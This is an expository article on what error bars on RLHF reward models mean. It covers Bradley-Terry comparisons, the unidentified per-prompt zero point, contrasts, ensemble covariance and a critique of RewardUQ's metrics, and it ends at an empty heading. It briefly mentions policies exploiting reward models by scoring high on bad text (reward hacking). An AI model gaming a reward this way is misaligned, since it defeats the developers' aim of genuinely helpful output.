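# What an uncertainty interval on a preference-trained reward describes

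## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and what the comparisons leave open

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. A higher reward should mean that people would prefer the response. Developers build reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive, while a network trained to imitate it can score millions of responses without anyone reading them. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training a language model against such a reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

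Some reward models also return an error bar, so that a response scores "1.3 ± 0.4" instead of 1.3. *RewardUQ* (2026), in which researchers at ETH Zurich compare methods for producing these error bars, describes two main uses for them. A developer can buy new human labels where the bars are wide, and can steer the language model away from responses whose high scores are based on little evidence. Both uses assume that the bar describes something the evidence bears on, and whether it does depends on how the score was learned from the comparisons.

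### From choices to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each pair becomes one record containing the prompt x, the response ranked higher and the response ranked lower. A set of these records is called a preference dataset.

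*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user prefers the longer answer. The comparison records only this preference, not how good either answer was.

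To turn wins into numbers, researchers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It assumes that response y beats response y' on prompt x with probability

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. The better response wins 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Under this model, people sometimes choose the worse response, and the assumed amount of this choice noise sets the reward's unit.

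Training looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. In practice it minimizes the loss

L(r) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

where the sum runs over the N records, y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Suppose the network currently puts one response 2 points above another. If the labeler agreed, the record adds 0.13 to the sum. If the labeler chose the other response, it adds 2.13, and training pushes the two rewards towards each other.

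Reward modeling has far less data per item than the sports analogy suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with a chatbot leaderboard that compared 130 language models 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response is compared only once, with one other response. That is too little data to estimate a separate reward for every response. The network can still estimate rewards because it computes them all from shared features of the text, so a comparison about presidents also changes the scores of other answers with similar features.

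### The missing zero

Now take any function c(x) of the prompt alone, and add it to the reward of every response to that prompt. For any two responses,

[r(x,y) + c(x)] − [r(x,y') + c(x)] = r(x,y) − r(x,y').

The Bradley-Terry probability depends on the reward only through this difference, so every choice keeps its probability and every dataset keeps its loss.

The quantity c(x) is a shift in reward that can differ between prompts by any amount. It could be plus 5 for the question about South Africa and minus 40 for a request to write a poem, and the reward would fit the comparisons exactly as well as before. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point, the level that counts as reward zero for a given prompt.

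Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not narrow the reward to a single function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies what can be learned about a reward from various kinds of data. It starts from the fact that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. Statisticians call such a reward partially identifiable. For within-prompt comparisons, Liu and colleagues write that "only reward differences are statistically identifiable".

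### Why optimization does not need the zero

This gap in the data has bothered practitioners surprisingly little, and the reason lies in what they do with the reward.

The simplest use is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Adding c(x) changes all n scores by the same amount, so the user gets the same response.

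Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y; π is the policy. Training looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses y that π produces. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The coefficient β is the price of moving. Developers charge that price because the reward model has learned from a limited range of responses, and a policy that wanders far outside it can collect high scores for bad text.

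This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a training method:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. π* is the solution because the objective for a single prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

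Replacing r(x,y) with r(x,y) + c(x) in the formula multiplies both the numerator and every term of Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels and the optimal policy stays the same. For example, if the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and β is 0.5, the optimal policy chooses the better one 88% of the time, whether their rewards are 1.3 and 0.3 or 101.3 and 100.3.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant a, however, changes the optimum exactly as dividing β by a would, because exp(a·r(x,y)/β) = exp(r(x,y)/(β/a)). In the example, doubling the rewards to 2.6 and 0.6 raises the probability of the better response from 88% to 98%, and so does halving β to 0.25 with the original rewards. A developer who tunes β by trial and error can therefore compensate for a change in the reward's unit without noticing it. The Bradley-Terry likelihood has no β to offset the change,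 so doubling a reward gap of 1 raises the predicted share of wins from 73% to 88%.

Rafailov and colleagues took the argument about the zero a step further. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term would require a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute. But it is a shift that depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of every comparison. The policy can therefore be trained directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for conventional reinforcement learning at its best setting, so discarding the level of the reward did not hurt performance there.

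A shift can still matter in some cases. Rafailov and colleagues point out that badly centered rewards can make the updates noisy and training unstable, even though a shift doesn't change the optimum. A shift can also affect decisions that pool responses from different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied developers' practice of scoring a large pool of responses to many prompts and keeping the top-scoring part, say 30%, as training data. There, a shift can move all the responses to one prompt above or below the cutoff. Within a single prompt, though, the location of zero doesn't matter as long as the reward is one number without an error bar.

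Error bars on a learned reward need a zero point, or at least a decision about it. Rafailov and colleagues remark in passing that estimated rewards usually need extra constraints before they have any statistical guarantees, because comparisons don't set this zero.

### Where the printed level comes from

Open a trained reward model, give it a response, and it prints 1.3 all the same. Something has picked a value of c(x).

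In a reward model that is just a table with one adjustable number per response, each comparison raises the winner's number and lowers the loser's by the same amount. The average over a prompt's responses therefore stays at its initial value throughout training, and that value is an arbitrary result of how the programmer filled in the table.

In a real network, the accident that sets the reward levels is harder to trace. All rewards come from the same weights, so an update that widens the gap between two answers about South Africa also shifts the scores of poems and recipes. The final levels depend on the initial weights, the order of the data, when training stops, and regularization, meaning the penalties that developers add to the loss to constrain the fit. *RewardUQ*, for example, penalizes weights for drifting from their initial values and pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair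 towards zero. These penalties settle the shift, but no comparison can show that they settled it wrongly.

Ouyang and colleagues noted that their loss does not change when the reward is shifted, so they set the reward's level by adding a constant that made responses written by their labelers score 0 on average. The constant was the same for every prompt, so the shifts of individual prompts relative to each other stayed as training had left them.

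Those relative shifts can be large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in six open reward models' scores lay between prompts. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, the share ranged from 34% to 64%, compared with about zero for human ratings of the same prompts. Three of the six models had learned from absolute ratings, so the lack of a fixed zero for each prompt in comparison data cannot be the whole explanation.

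The levels can still carry real information about quality, although the comparison loss does not require it. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do differ from prompt to prompt, the researchers subtracted from each score the model's average score for separate reference responses to that prompt, then kept the top 30% of the pool. For the three models trained on comparisons alone, this subtraction lowered the average human rating of the kept responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A network that learns which features make one answer better than another will also apply them across prompts, and apparently this often works. Checking whether it worked requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as the human ratings used here.

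### Three kinds of error bar

Most methods in *RewardUQ* give a response the interval r(x,y) ± k·u(x,y), where u measures uncertainty and the multiplier k sets how conservative the interval is. The shared formula makes it easy to miss that people use quite different quantities for u.

Suppose 100 people independently compare the same two responses and 73 choose y. The estimated gap in reward is log(73/27), or about 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.44. The 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval. If the comparison were repeated many times with new people, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap. Liu and colleagues survey many such results for the Bradley-Terry model, mostly for fixed sets of competitors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*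 (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) extends the approach to rewards for individual question-answer pairs, learned from raters of differing reliability.

A Bayesian credible interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that the researcher chooses before seeing any data. The comparisons then update the prior, and a 95% credible interval contains the reward with probability 95%, given the data, the model and the prior. One common version, which *RewardUQ* tests, freezes the language model, represents each response as a list of numbers z, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. The prior on the weights is a bell curve around zero. The comparisons update the weights only through the difference between the winner's z and the loser's. If paired responses never differ along some direction in z, the comparisons add no information about that direction, and the interval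 there stays as wide as it was under the prior.

When the data can determine a quantity, its confidence and credible intervals are usually nearly the same once there is plenty of data. A developer can instead report the spread of an ensemble, which is the standard deviation of the scores from several reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds or different samples of the comparisons. This spread measures how much the score depends on whatever the developer varied. It may be a good warning sign, but nothing guarantees that the average plus or minus two standard deviations contains the true reward 95% of the time, or any particular share of the time.

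### Too little data, or people who disagree

All three kinds of interval, as described so far, describe uncertainty that more data could remove. If the earlier example had 10,000 people instead of 100, in the same proportions, the standard error would fall from 0.23 to 0.023, and the interval would narrow tightly around 1.0. But 2,700 people would still have chosen the other response. They may have misread something, or they may want something different from an answer.

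The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish wavering by individual annotators from disagreement between them. Sun and colleagues show that the model can be derived without any wavering. They assume that each annotator is drawn at random and judges consistently, by the true reward plus a personal bias. If the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the probability is still exactly 73%. On this reading, 73% is the share of the population that prefers y, and choice noise is disagreement between annotators.

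Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Collecting more judgments from similar labelers would shrink the 1.5-point margin, which reflects how many judgments were counted, but it would not push the agreement rate towards 100%.

Some reward models' uncertainty intervals represent disagreement among people. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) examines models that predict an average and a standard deviation for each response, and trains them on datasets in which several people judged the same pair. A large standard deviation from such a model can mean that people disagree about the response, however much data there is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the model's uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble and people's disagreement by the differences among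 their annotations, then combines the two into an adjusted score. That may be sensible for a cautious system, but the combined score no longer shows whether collecting more labels would help. Where each pair has only one judgment, as is common, disagreement can't be observed directly and the model has to infer it from similar pairs.

A reader who sees "1.3 ± 0.4" in a paper or a log file should first ask whether the 0.4 comes from hypothetical repetitions of the data, a prior, the choice of random seeds, or disagreement among raters. The 1.3 is harder to interpret. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to this prompt gives a new function that fits every comparison equally well, picks the same best of n and leads to the same optimal policy, but scores this response 11.3. Since the comparisons give no basis for choosing 1.3 over 11.3, it is unclear what quantity the interval from 0.9 to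 1.7 describes.

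## Which reward quantities can carry an interval

Unlike a single score, the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt gives an interval a clear target. Developers also want intervals for quantities that are harder to classify, such as the average reward of a policy or the difference between a poem's score and a recipe's. One condition on the weights that a quantity puts on individual scores determines whether it gives an interval a clear target.

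### The contrast criterion

Write the quantity of interest as a weighted sum of rewards,

T(r) = Σ a(x,y) r(x,y),

where the sum runs over prompts and responses, and most of the weights a(x,y) are zero. For the score of one response, the only nonzero weight is a 1 on that response. For the gap between two responses, the weights are 1 and −1. Adding a prompt-dependent shift c(x) to the reward changes T by

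Σ c(x) A(x), where A(x) is the sum of a(x,y) over the responses to prompt x.

If A(x) is zero for every prompt, T is a contrast and no shift c(x) can change it. Otherwise, we can choose c(x) to give T any value without changing the probability of any possible dataset.

Comparisons alone cannot guarantee a finite interval for a quantity T that is not a contrast. Suppose a procedure turns comparisons into an interval that contains the true T at least 95% of the time, whatever the true reward is. For any number M, some shifted version of the true reward has T = M and generates every dataset with the same probability, so the interval must also contain M at least 95% of the time. But the chance that a bounded interval reaches as far as M falls to zero as M grows, so the procedure must return an unbounded interval at least 95% of the time. Anyone who reports a short interval for such a T has either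 given up the guarantee or assumed something beyond the comparisons.

A reward quantity must be a contrast to carry an interval, but not every contrast can carry one. Suppose people compared response A with B, and C with D, for the same prompt, but made no comparisons between the two pairs. Adding 5 to the rewards of both A and B doesn't change the probabilities for either comparison, so the gap between A and C could be anything. The contrast's weights must add to zero within each group of responses linked by comparisons.

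Suppose T is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights sum to zero within each group of responses linked by comparisons. Unlimited data would then determine T exactly. The reward gap between two directly compared responses is the log odds of a win, log(p/(1−p)), which can be estimated from the votes. If people compared A with B and B with C, we can add the two gaps to get A − C = (A − B) + (B − C), and the same method works for any two linked responses. We can write T in terms of these gaps by choosing one response in each group and subtracting its reward from every reward in that group. This doesn't change T, because the weights in each group sum to zero.

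With limited data, the interval can still be too wide to be useful. If 100 people compare A with B and another 100 compare B with C, and both votes split 73 to 27, each gap has a standard error of 0.23. The gap between A and C has a standard error of 0.32 because it combines the errors of the other two. If A and B were compared only once and A won, an exact 95% interval for A's chance of winning runs from 2.5% to 100%, and the interval for the gap runs from −3.7 to infinity. Sun and colleagues pointed out that most responses in a preference dataset are compared only once.

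### Estimable functions

Statisticians have long called quantities that pass such a test estimable. *The Four Types of Estimable Functions*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, defines the term for linear models, in which the observations Y have expected values Xβ. Here β lists the unknown parameters, and each row of the matrix X records how they enter one observation. A weighted sum of parameters Lβ is estimable if some weighted sum of the observations has Lβ as its expected value. Any weighted sum of the observations KY has expected value KXβ, so Lβ is estimable only if L = KX for some K, which means that L is a weighted sum of the rows of X.

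In comparison data, β is the list of rewards, and each row of X has a 1 for one response, a −1 for its opponent and zeros elsewhere. Comparing A with B and B with C gives the rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Their sum is (1, 0, −1), which represents the reward gap between A and C. No weighted sum of the rows gives (1, 0, 0), which represents the reward of A alone, because the entries of each row, and therefore of any weighted sum, add to zero.

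The definition doesn't carry over exactly to votes, because their expected value isn't linear in the rewards. The test on the rows of X still applies, because the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends on the rewards only through the differences in Xβ. If L is not a linear combination of the rows, the rewards can change in a way that alters Lβ without changing any difference. For linked comparisons, the changes that preserve every difference are the shifts c(x).

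The same fact shows up in the usual formula for standard errors, which uses the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharper peak gives a smaller error, but along c(x) the log-likelihood is flat, however many comparisons there are. Liu and colleagues give the standard result that the covariance of the estimates is the inverse of the information matrix (the matrix of curvatures), divided by the number of comparisons. For a plain table of rewards, that matrix has no inverse, so software that reports a standard error for a single reward must have used a constraint, a penalty or a prior.

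### Sorting the candidates

| Quantity | Effect of adding c(x) | Interval from linked comparisons? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap r(x,y) − r(x,y') | None | Yes |
| Probability that y beats y' | None | Yes |
| r(x,y) minus the average reward under π_ref for x | None | Yes |
| Difference in average reward between π and π_ref on the same prompts | None | Yes |
| Reward r(x,y) of one response | Moves by c(x) | No |
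| Whether r(x,y) is above zero | Can flip | No |
| r(x,y) − r(x',y') for two different prompts | Moves by c(x) − c(x') | No |

A win probability rises with the gap between two rewards, which is a weighted sum of them, so a developer can get an interval for the probability by applying the logistic function to the ends of the gap's interval. For 73 votes out of 100, the gap's interval of 0.55 to 1.44 becomes a win probability between 63% and 81%. Ranks work in a similar way. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which ranks language models for a given kind of prompt, first builds confidence sets for all the differences in quality at once and then derives the ranks compatible with them.

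Subtracting the average under the reference policy gives the response y a weight of 1 − π_ref(y|x) and every other response y' a weight of −π_ref(y'|x). These weights sum to zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one. The weights in the difference in value between two policies sum to zero for the same reason. The requirement that comparisons link the responses is hard to meet here, because the average covers everything the reference policy might write, and people have compared almost none of it. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) built a confidence set out of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. Because comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point, this set limits differences in reward but not the reward of any single response, so they subtract the average reward of a reference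 distribution before looking for the worst case.

The rule "above zero means good" fails because c(x) can move any response's reward across zero. A developer who needs a threshold can instead check whether a response scores higher than a particular answer to the same prompt, which is a contrast.

The difference in reward across prompts is the unsupported quantity most easily mistaken for a supported one, because its weights, 1 and −1, add to zero overall, though not within either prompt. Papers often understate the ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, for example, describes the Bradley-Terry reward as identifiable "up to an additive constant". That is exact for one prompt, but a thousand prompts have a thousand constants. Comparisons can support a difference between gaps on two prompts, which shows whether the better answer about South Africa wins by more than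 the better poem does. Even that relies on the assumed amount of choice noise, since a single vote records the direction of a preference and not its strength, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank*.

### How a formula can seem to supply the level

Reward models use a formula rather than a separate number for every response, and the formula can make it look as if the comparisons support an interval on a quantity when they don't. Suppose the reward depends only on length, r(x,y) = η ℓ(x,y), with ℓ in hundreds of words, and the comparisons give η = 0.5 ± 0.1. A 300-word answer then scores 1.5 ± 0.3, which is a finite interval for a single response, obtained from comparisons alone.

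If length is instead recorded as hundreds of words above 200, all differences in length stay the same, so the estimate of η is still 0.5 ± 0.1. But a 300-word answer now scores 0.5 ± 0.1, and a 200-word answer scores exactly 0, with no uncertainty. The gap between a 300-word and a 100-word answer is 1.0 ± 0.2 in both versions. On every prompt, the first formula gives zero reward to an empty answer, while the second gives it to a 200-word answer. The intervals for single responses depend on that choice and on the assumption that the reward has no further prompt-dependent term c(x), which no comparison can check.

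Real reward models replace length with a long list of features taken from a language model (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and η becomes a list of weights. Liu and colleagues show that fitting these weights is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If those differences cover every direction, the comparisons determine all of η, and therefore a number for every response to every prompt. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* also gives the reward a fixed number of parameters and derives the uncertainty of their estimates. These results hold if the formula is right about differences in reward. Reading the output as a level requires the formula to be right about the level too, and with 4,096 features it is hard even to find out which kind of answer the formula puts at zero.

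Training the whole network makes this less clear-cut but doesn't remove it. If the network is flexible enough to add any c(x) to the reward, training doesn't determine the reward's level; otherwise, the level comes from the network's design. That level may be a good guess, as it was for some of the models Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested.

### Wide intervals around a narrow gap

Reward ensembles make the problem easy to see. Suppose three reward models score two responses, A and B, to the same prompt:

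| | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| Model 3 | −2.1 | −2.8 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.77 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation | 2.05 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

All three models score A above B by nearly the same amount. But with a multiplier of 2, the interval for A runs from −4.1 to 4.1 and the interval for B from −4.8 to 3.2. Because these overlap almost entirely, a developer might wrongly conclude that the models don't consistently rank one response above the other. The intervals are wide because the models differ in the baseline reward they give responses to this prompt, which the comparisons never fixed.

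The arithmetic is short. Let a and b be the deviations of a model's two scores from their averages over the ensemble. Then (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, and averaging over the models gives

Var(A − B) = Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A,B).

The variances of the two scores are 4.210 and 4.003, and their covariance is 4.105. The variance of the gap is therefore 4.210 + 4.003 − 2 × 4.105 = 0.003, and its standard deviation is about 0.055. If the two scores varied independently, the covariance would be zero and the standard deviation of the gap would be 2.87. A shift that a model applies to both responses adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance, so it cancels out of the gap's variance.

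We can therefore conclude little about the preference when the intervals for A and B overlap, but if they don't touch, the interval for the gap, with the same multiplier k, also excludes zero. This follows because the standard deviation of A − B can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard deviations, which it reaches only when the scores move in exactly opposite directions. So a rule that accepts a preference only when the intervals don't touch is cautious, and how cautious depends on the levels. Even for independent scores with equal standard deviations u, it requires a gap of 2ku, when √2·ku would be enough.

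### What RewardUQ tested

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of reward-model error bars so far, and it uses this kind of rule. Its four methods each attach an interval to a single response, but they differ in how they compute the uncertainty u. The first trains 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model and uses the standard deviation of their rewards as u. The second trains eight sets of low-rank adapters, small add-on weights throughout the language model. The third takes a policy trained by Direct Preference Optimization and switches off random parts of its last stage 20 times, computing the reward from the policy's probabilities each time. The fourth is the Bayesian linear head. The researchers set the multiplier k to 2 for the small networks and the random switching, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so that the Bayesian head's interval would hold about 38% of a bell-shaped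 posterior.

The researchers count a prediction about a pair of responses as "confident" when the two intervals don't overlap. They also use the ends of the intervals to bound the probability that y beats y′. The upper bound is σ(top end for y − bottom end for y′), and the lower bound is σ(bottom end for y − top end for y′). In the three-model example, the lower bound on A's chance of beating B is below 0.1% and the upper bound is above 99.9%. The interval for the gap between A and B, 0.77 ± 0.12, gives a range of 66% to 71%.

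Three kinds of measure follow. The first is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score.

A ranking score then rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. Write W for the accuracy, and CT and CF for the shares of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, or confident and wrong. The score is

CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

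A model with 80% accuracy that is confident and right on 40% of pairs, and confident and wrong on 2%, scores about 0.42. If its members' reward levels drifted apart and half of those confident pairs no longer counted as confident, the score would fall to 0.21, although the model would still predict every choice as before.

The remaining measures concern calibration. The researchers sort pairs into bins by predicted win probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed share of wins; the average discrepancy is the expected calibration error. They do the same for the bounds but count only violations, such as a lower bound above the observed share. Each pair is counted once in each order because the order is arbitrary. Reversing the order turns a lower bound into an upper bound, so one number covers violations of both.

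The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 training pairs labeled by AI. They discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, then chose the setting with the best ranking score from the rest. They also trained on two more datasets, of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested everything on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. They started from Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and the random switching take more compute to run, so the researchers used those only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

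No method was best throughout, though the Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings. It fell behind the small networks on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general Qwen model. When they started from a general model, they did worse than the methods that adjust the language model. Gains leveled off as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. Calibration errors mostly stayed below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04, although the bound error of the small networks jumped on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

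Two of these measures test contrasts. Accuracy depends only on the sign of r(x,y) − r(x,y'), and the calibration error only on its size, so the finding that Skywork models pick the preferred response more often holds wherever each model puts its zero. The ranking score and the bound error depend on the width of each response's own interval, and therefore on how the method and its training set the reward levels. If we subtract from each model's scores in the three-model example its average score for A and B, the two intervals shrink to 0.38 ± 0.06 and −0.38 ± 0.06. The prediction changes from unconfident to confident, although no predicted choice has changed. The researchers know that levels can inflate the spread, and include a penalty against this in their ensembles. But some methods constrain the levels more tightly than others, which may account for part of the difference between their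 ranking scores. The published scores don't show how large that part is.

A confident mistake is still a real mistake, because when the intervals for two responses don't overlap, the interval for the gap between them excludes zero. An unconfident prediction can mean either that the model lacks evidence about the pair or only that the ensemble members disagree about the overall reward level for the prompt. The developer can tell these apart using rewards the ensemble already produces, by computing the standard deviation of the difference instead of combining the two responses' standard deviations. Some methods for choosing which pairs to label next already do this. Liu and colleagues list the variance of r(x,y) − r(x,y') among the standard criteria.

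Another weakness of the bound error is that it counts only violations, so bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would score a perfect zero. *RewardUQ* relies on the ranking score to penalize wide bounds, but the levels affect that score the most.

### Why one vote per pair is a weak test

Even if a developer switches to intervals for the gap, checking them against held-out votes is still hard because the true gap is never recorded. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring how well predicted gaps correlate with true ones, but note that real datasets generally lack the true values. The developer usually has only one vote per pair, and a single vote can't show that an interval such as "y wins between 60% and 80% of the time" is wrong.

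Pooling pairs is a limited check on the intervals because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the model gives that same interval, 60% to 80%, to a thousand pairs, and the preferred responses win 70% of the votes. The bound error is zero. But the true probability could be 50% for half of the pairs and 90% for the other half, which also averages 70%, and then all thousand intervals would be wrong.

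A second, independent vote on each pair would expose this. If the true probabilities all lay between 60% and 80% and averaged 70%, two voters would agree on at most 60% of pairs. In the scenario with 50% and 90%, they agree on 66%. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) develop this idea into a general theory in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. They start with X-rays for which a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or they may be an even mix of clear positives and clear negatives that the model can't distinguish. With one doctor's label per scan, the two cases look the same. Two doctors would disagree half of the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained with one label per input can learn the total uncertainty, but not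 how much of it comes from the model's ignorance.

In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) considered intervals for a yes-or-no probability that assume nothing about how the probability varies from one input to the next. She proved that if no input ever repeats, any such 95% interval must also contain the yes or no itself, coded as 1 or 0, at least 95% of the time. If every response in a dataset truly beat its opponent 70% of the time, her bound implies that the intervals would have an average length of at least 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many comparisons were collected. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that the intervals can shrink once the number of observations reaches roughly the square root of the effective number of distinct inputs, which is about when repeats start to appear. Responses that a language model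 writes afresh for each comparison hardly ever repeat by chance, so to get short intervals a developer has to either arrange repeats or make an assumption, such as that rewards are linear in the features. Single votes test that assumption only on average.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains language models to predict the share of raters who prefer a response, found too few human votes per pair in most existing datasets. It instead used ten votes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for each of 1,000 test prompts. This makes it feasible to test these predictions, but the votes capture variation in Gemini's judgments rather than disagreement among people. Where several people voted on the same pair, developers can score predictions against the observed share instead of the majority's choice, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does. Even ten votes give an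 imprecise estimate for a single pair. If a response has a 70% chance of winning each vote, the observed share has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

A direct test of gap intervals is feasible, though. Having 100 people judge each of 200 pairs takes 20,000 judgments, about a third of the number of pairs in UltraFeedback's training set. Where the vote splits about 73 to 27, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.23. The developer could then count how many of the 200 measured gaps fall outside the model's intervals for r(x,y) − r(x,y'), after allowing for measurement error.

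## How the choice of zero changes the intervals but not the differences

Software for the Bradley-Terry model usually prints a standard error next to every score, although comparisons alone can't determine one. To compute it, the software adds an identifying constraint, an equation that only one of the equally good solutions satisfies. Programs add different equations, so two analysts with the same data can correctly report very different error bars for the same response.

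### Constraints that fix the zero

Suppose a prompt has n responses linked by comparisons, and r_i is the reward of response i. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, name two common constraints. The reference constraint sets one response's reward to zero, say r_1 = 0. The sum constraint, r_1 + … + r_n = 0, puts zero at the average of the n rewards. The reference constraint is the default in BradleyTerry2, a widely used R package. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also uses it for language models, setting the first model's score to zero.

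Both are cases of a weighted constraint,

w_1 r_1 + … + w_n r_n = 0, with weights that add to 1.

The reference constraint puts all the weight on one response, and the sum constraint gives each response a weight of 1/n. The weights could also be the probabilities π_ref(y|x), which would put zero at the average reward under the reference policy. Weights that add to zero don't work because all the rewards can still move up or down together. For example, r_A − r_B = 0 allows this shift and also forces A and B to have equal rewards, even though voters may have preferred one of them.

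Some constraints aren't linear in the rewards. Bradley and Terry worked with strengths, written e^(r_i) here, and many theoretical papers make the strengths add to 1, which differs from making the rewards add to 0. *Lagrangian Inference for Ranking Problems* (2021) allows any smooth equation that fixes the level. When the errors are small, such an equation behaves like a weighted constraint. If the strengths add to 1, each response's weight is its share of the total strength, so the responses with the highest rewards count most.

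### What happens to the covariance matrix

*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) derives how the standard errors depend on the weights. Suppose we have fitted the model under some constraint, giving estimates r̂_i and their covariance matrix V, which has the variances on its diagonal. We can switch to a new constraint with weights w without refitting, by subtracting the weighted average s = Σ w_k r̂_k from every estimate.

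This shift changes the error bars because s is estimated from the data, so subtracting it carries its error into every score. Adding a fixed number does not change the error bars. For example, Arena, a company that ranks language models by users' votes, multiplies its Bradley-Terry coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 so that they look like chess ratings. Adding the 1000 moves every interval but leaves its width the same.

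The new covariance of responses i and j is

V'_ij = V_ij − Cov(r̂_i, s) − Cov(r̂_j, s) + Var(s),

or, for the whole matrix, V' = (I − 1wᵀ) V (I − 1wᵀ)ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones.

Subtracting s from every estimate is a shift like c(x), so it cancels out of every contrast. Each contrast has the same estimate as before in every possible dataset, so its variance is also unchanged.

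A constraint can't make up for missing data. Wu and colleagues show that the best-fitting rewards exist only if, however we split the responses into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. So a response that has won all its comparisons gets an infinite estimate under any of these constraints. Most preference datasets compare each response only once, so explicit constraints are mainly useful for leaderboards and surveys with repeated comparisons. Neural reward models get their zero from how developers train them.

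### Three responses and four zeros

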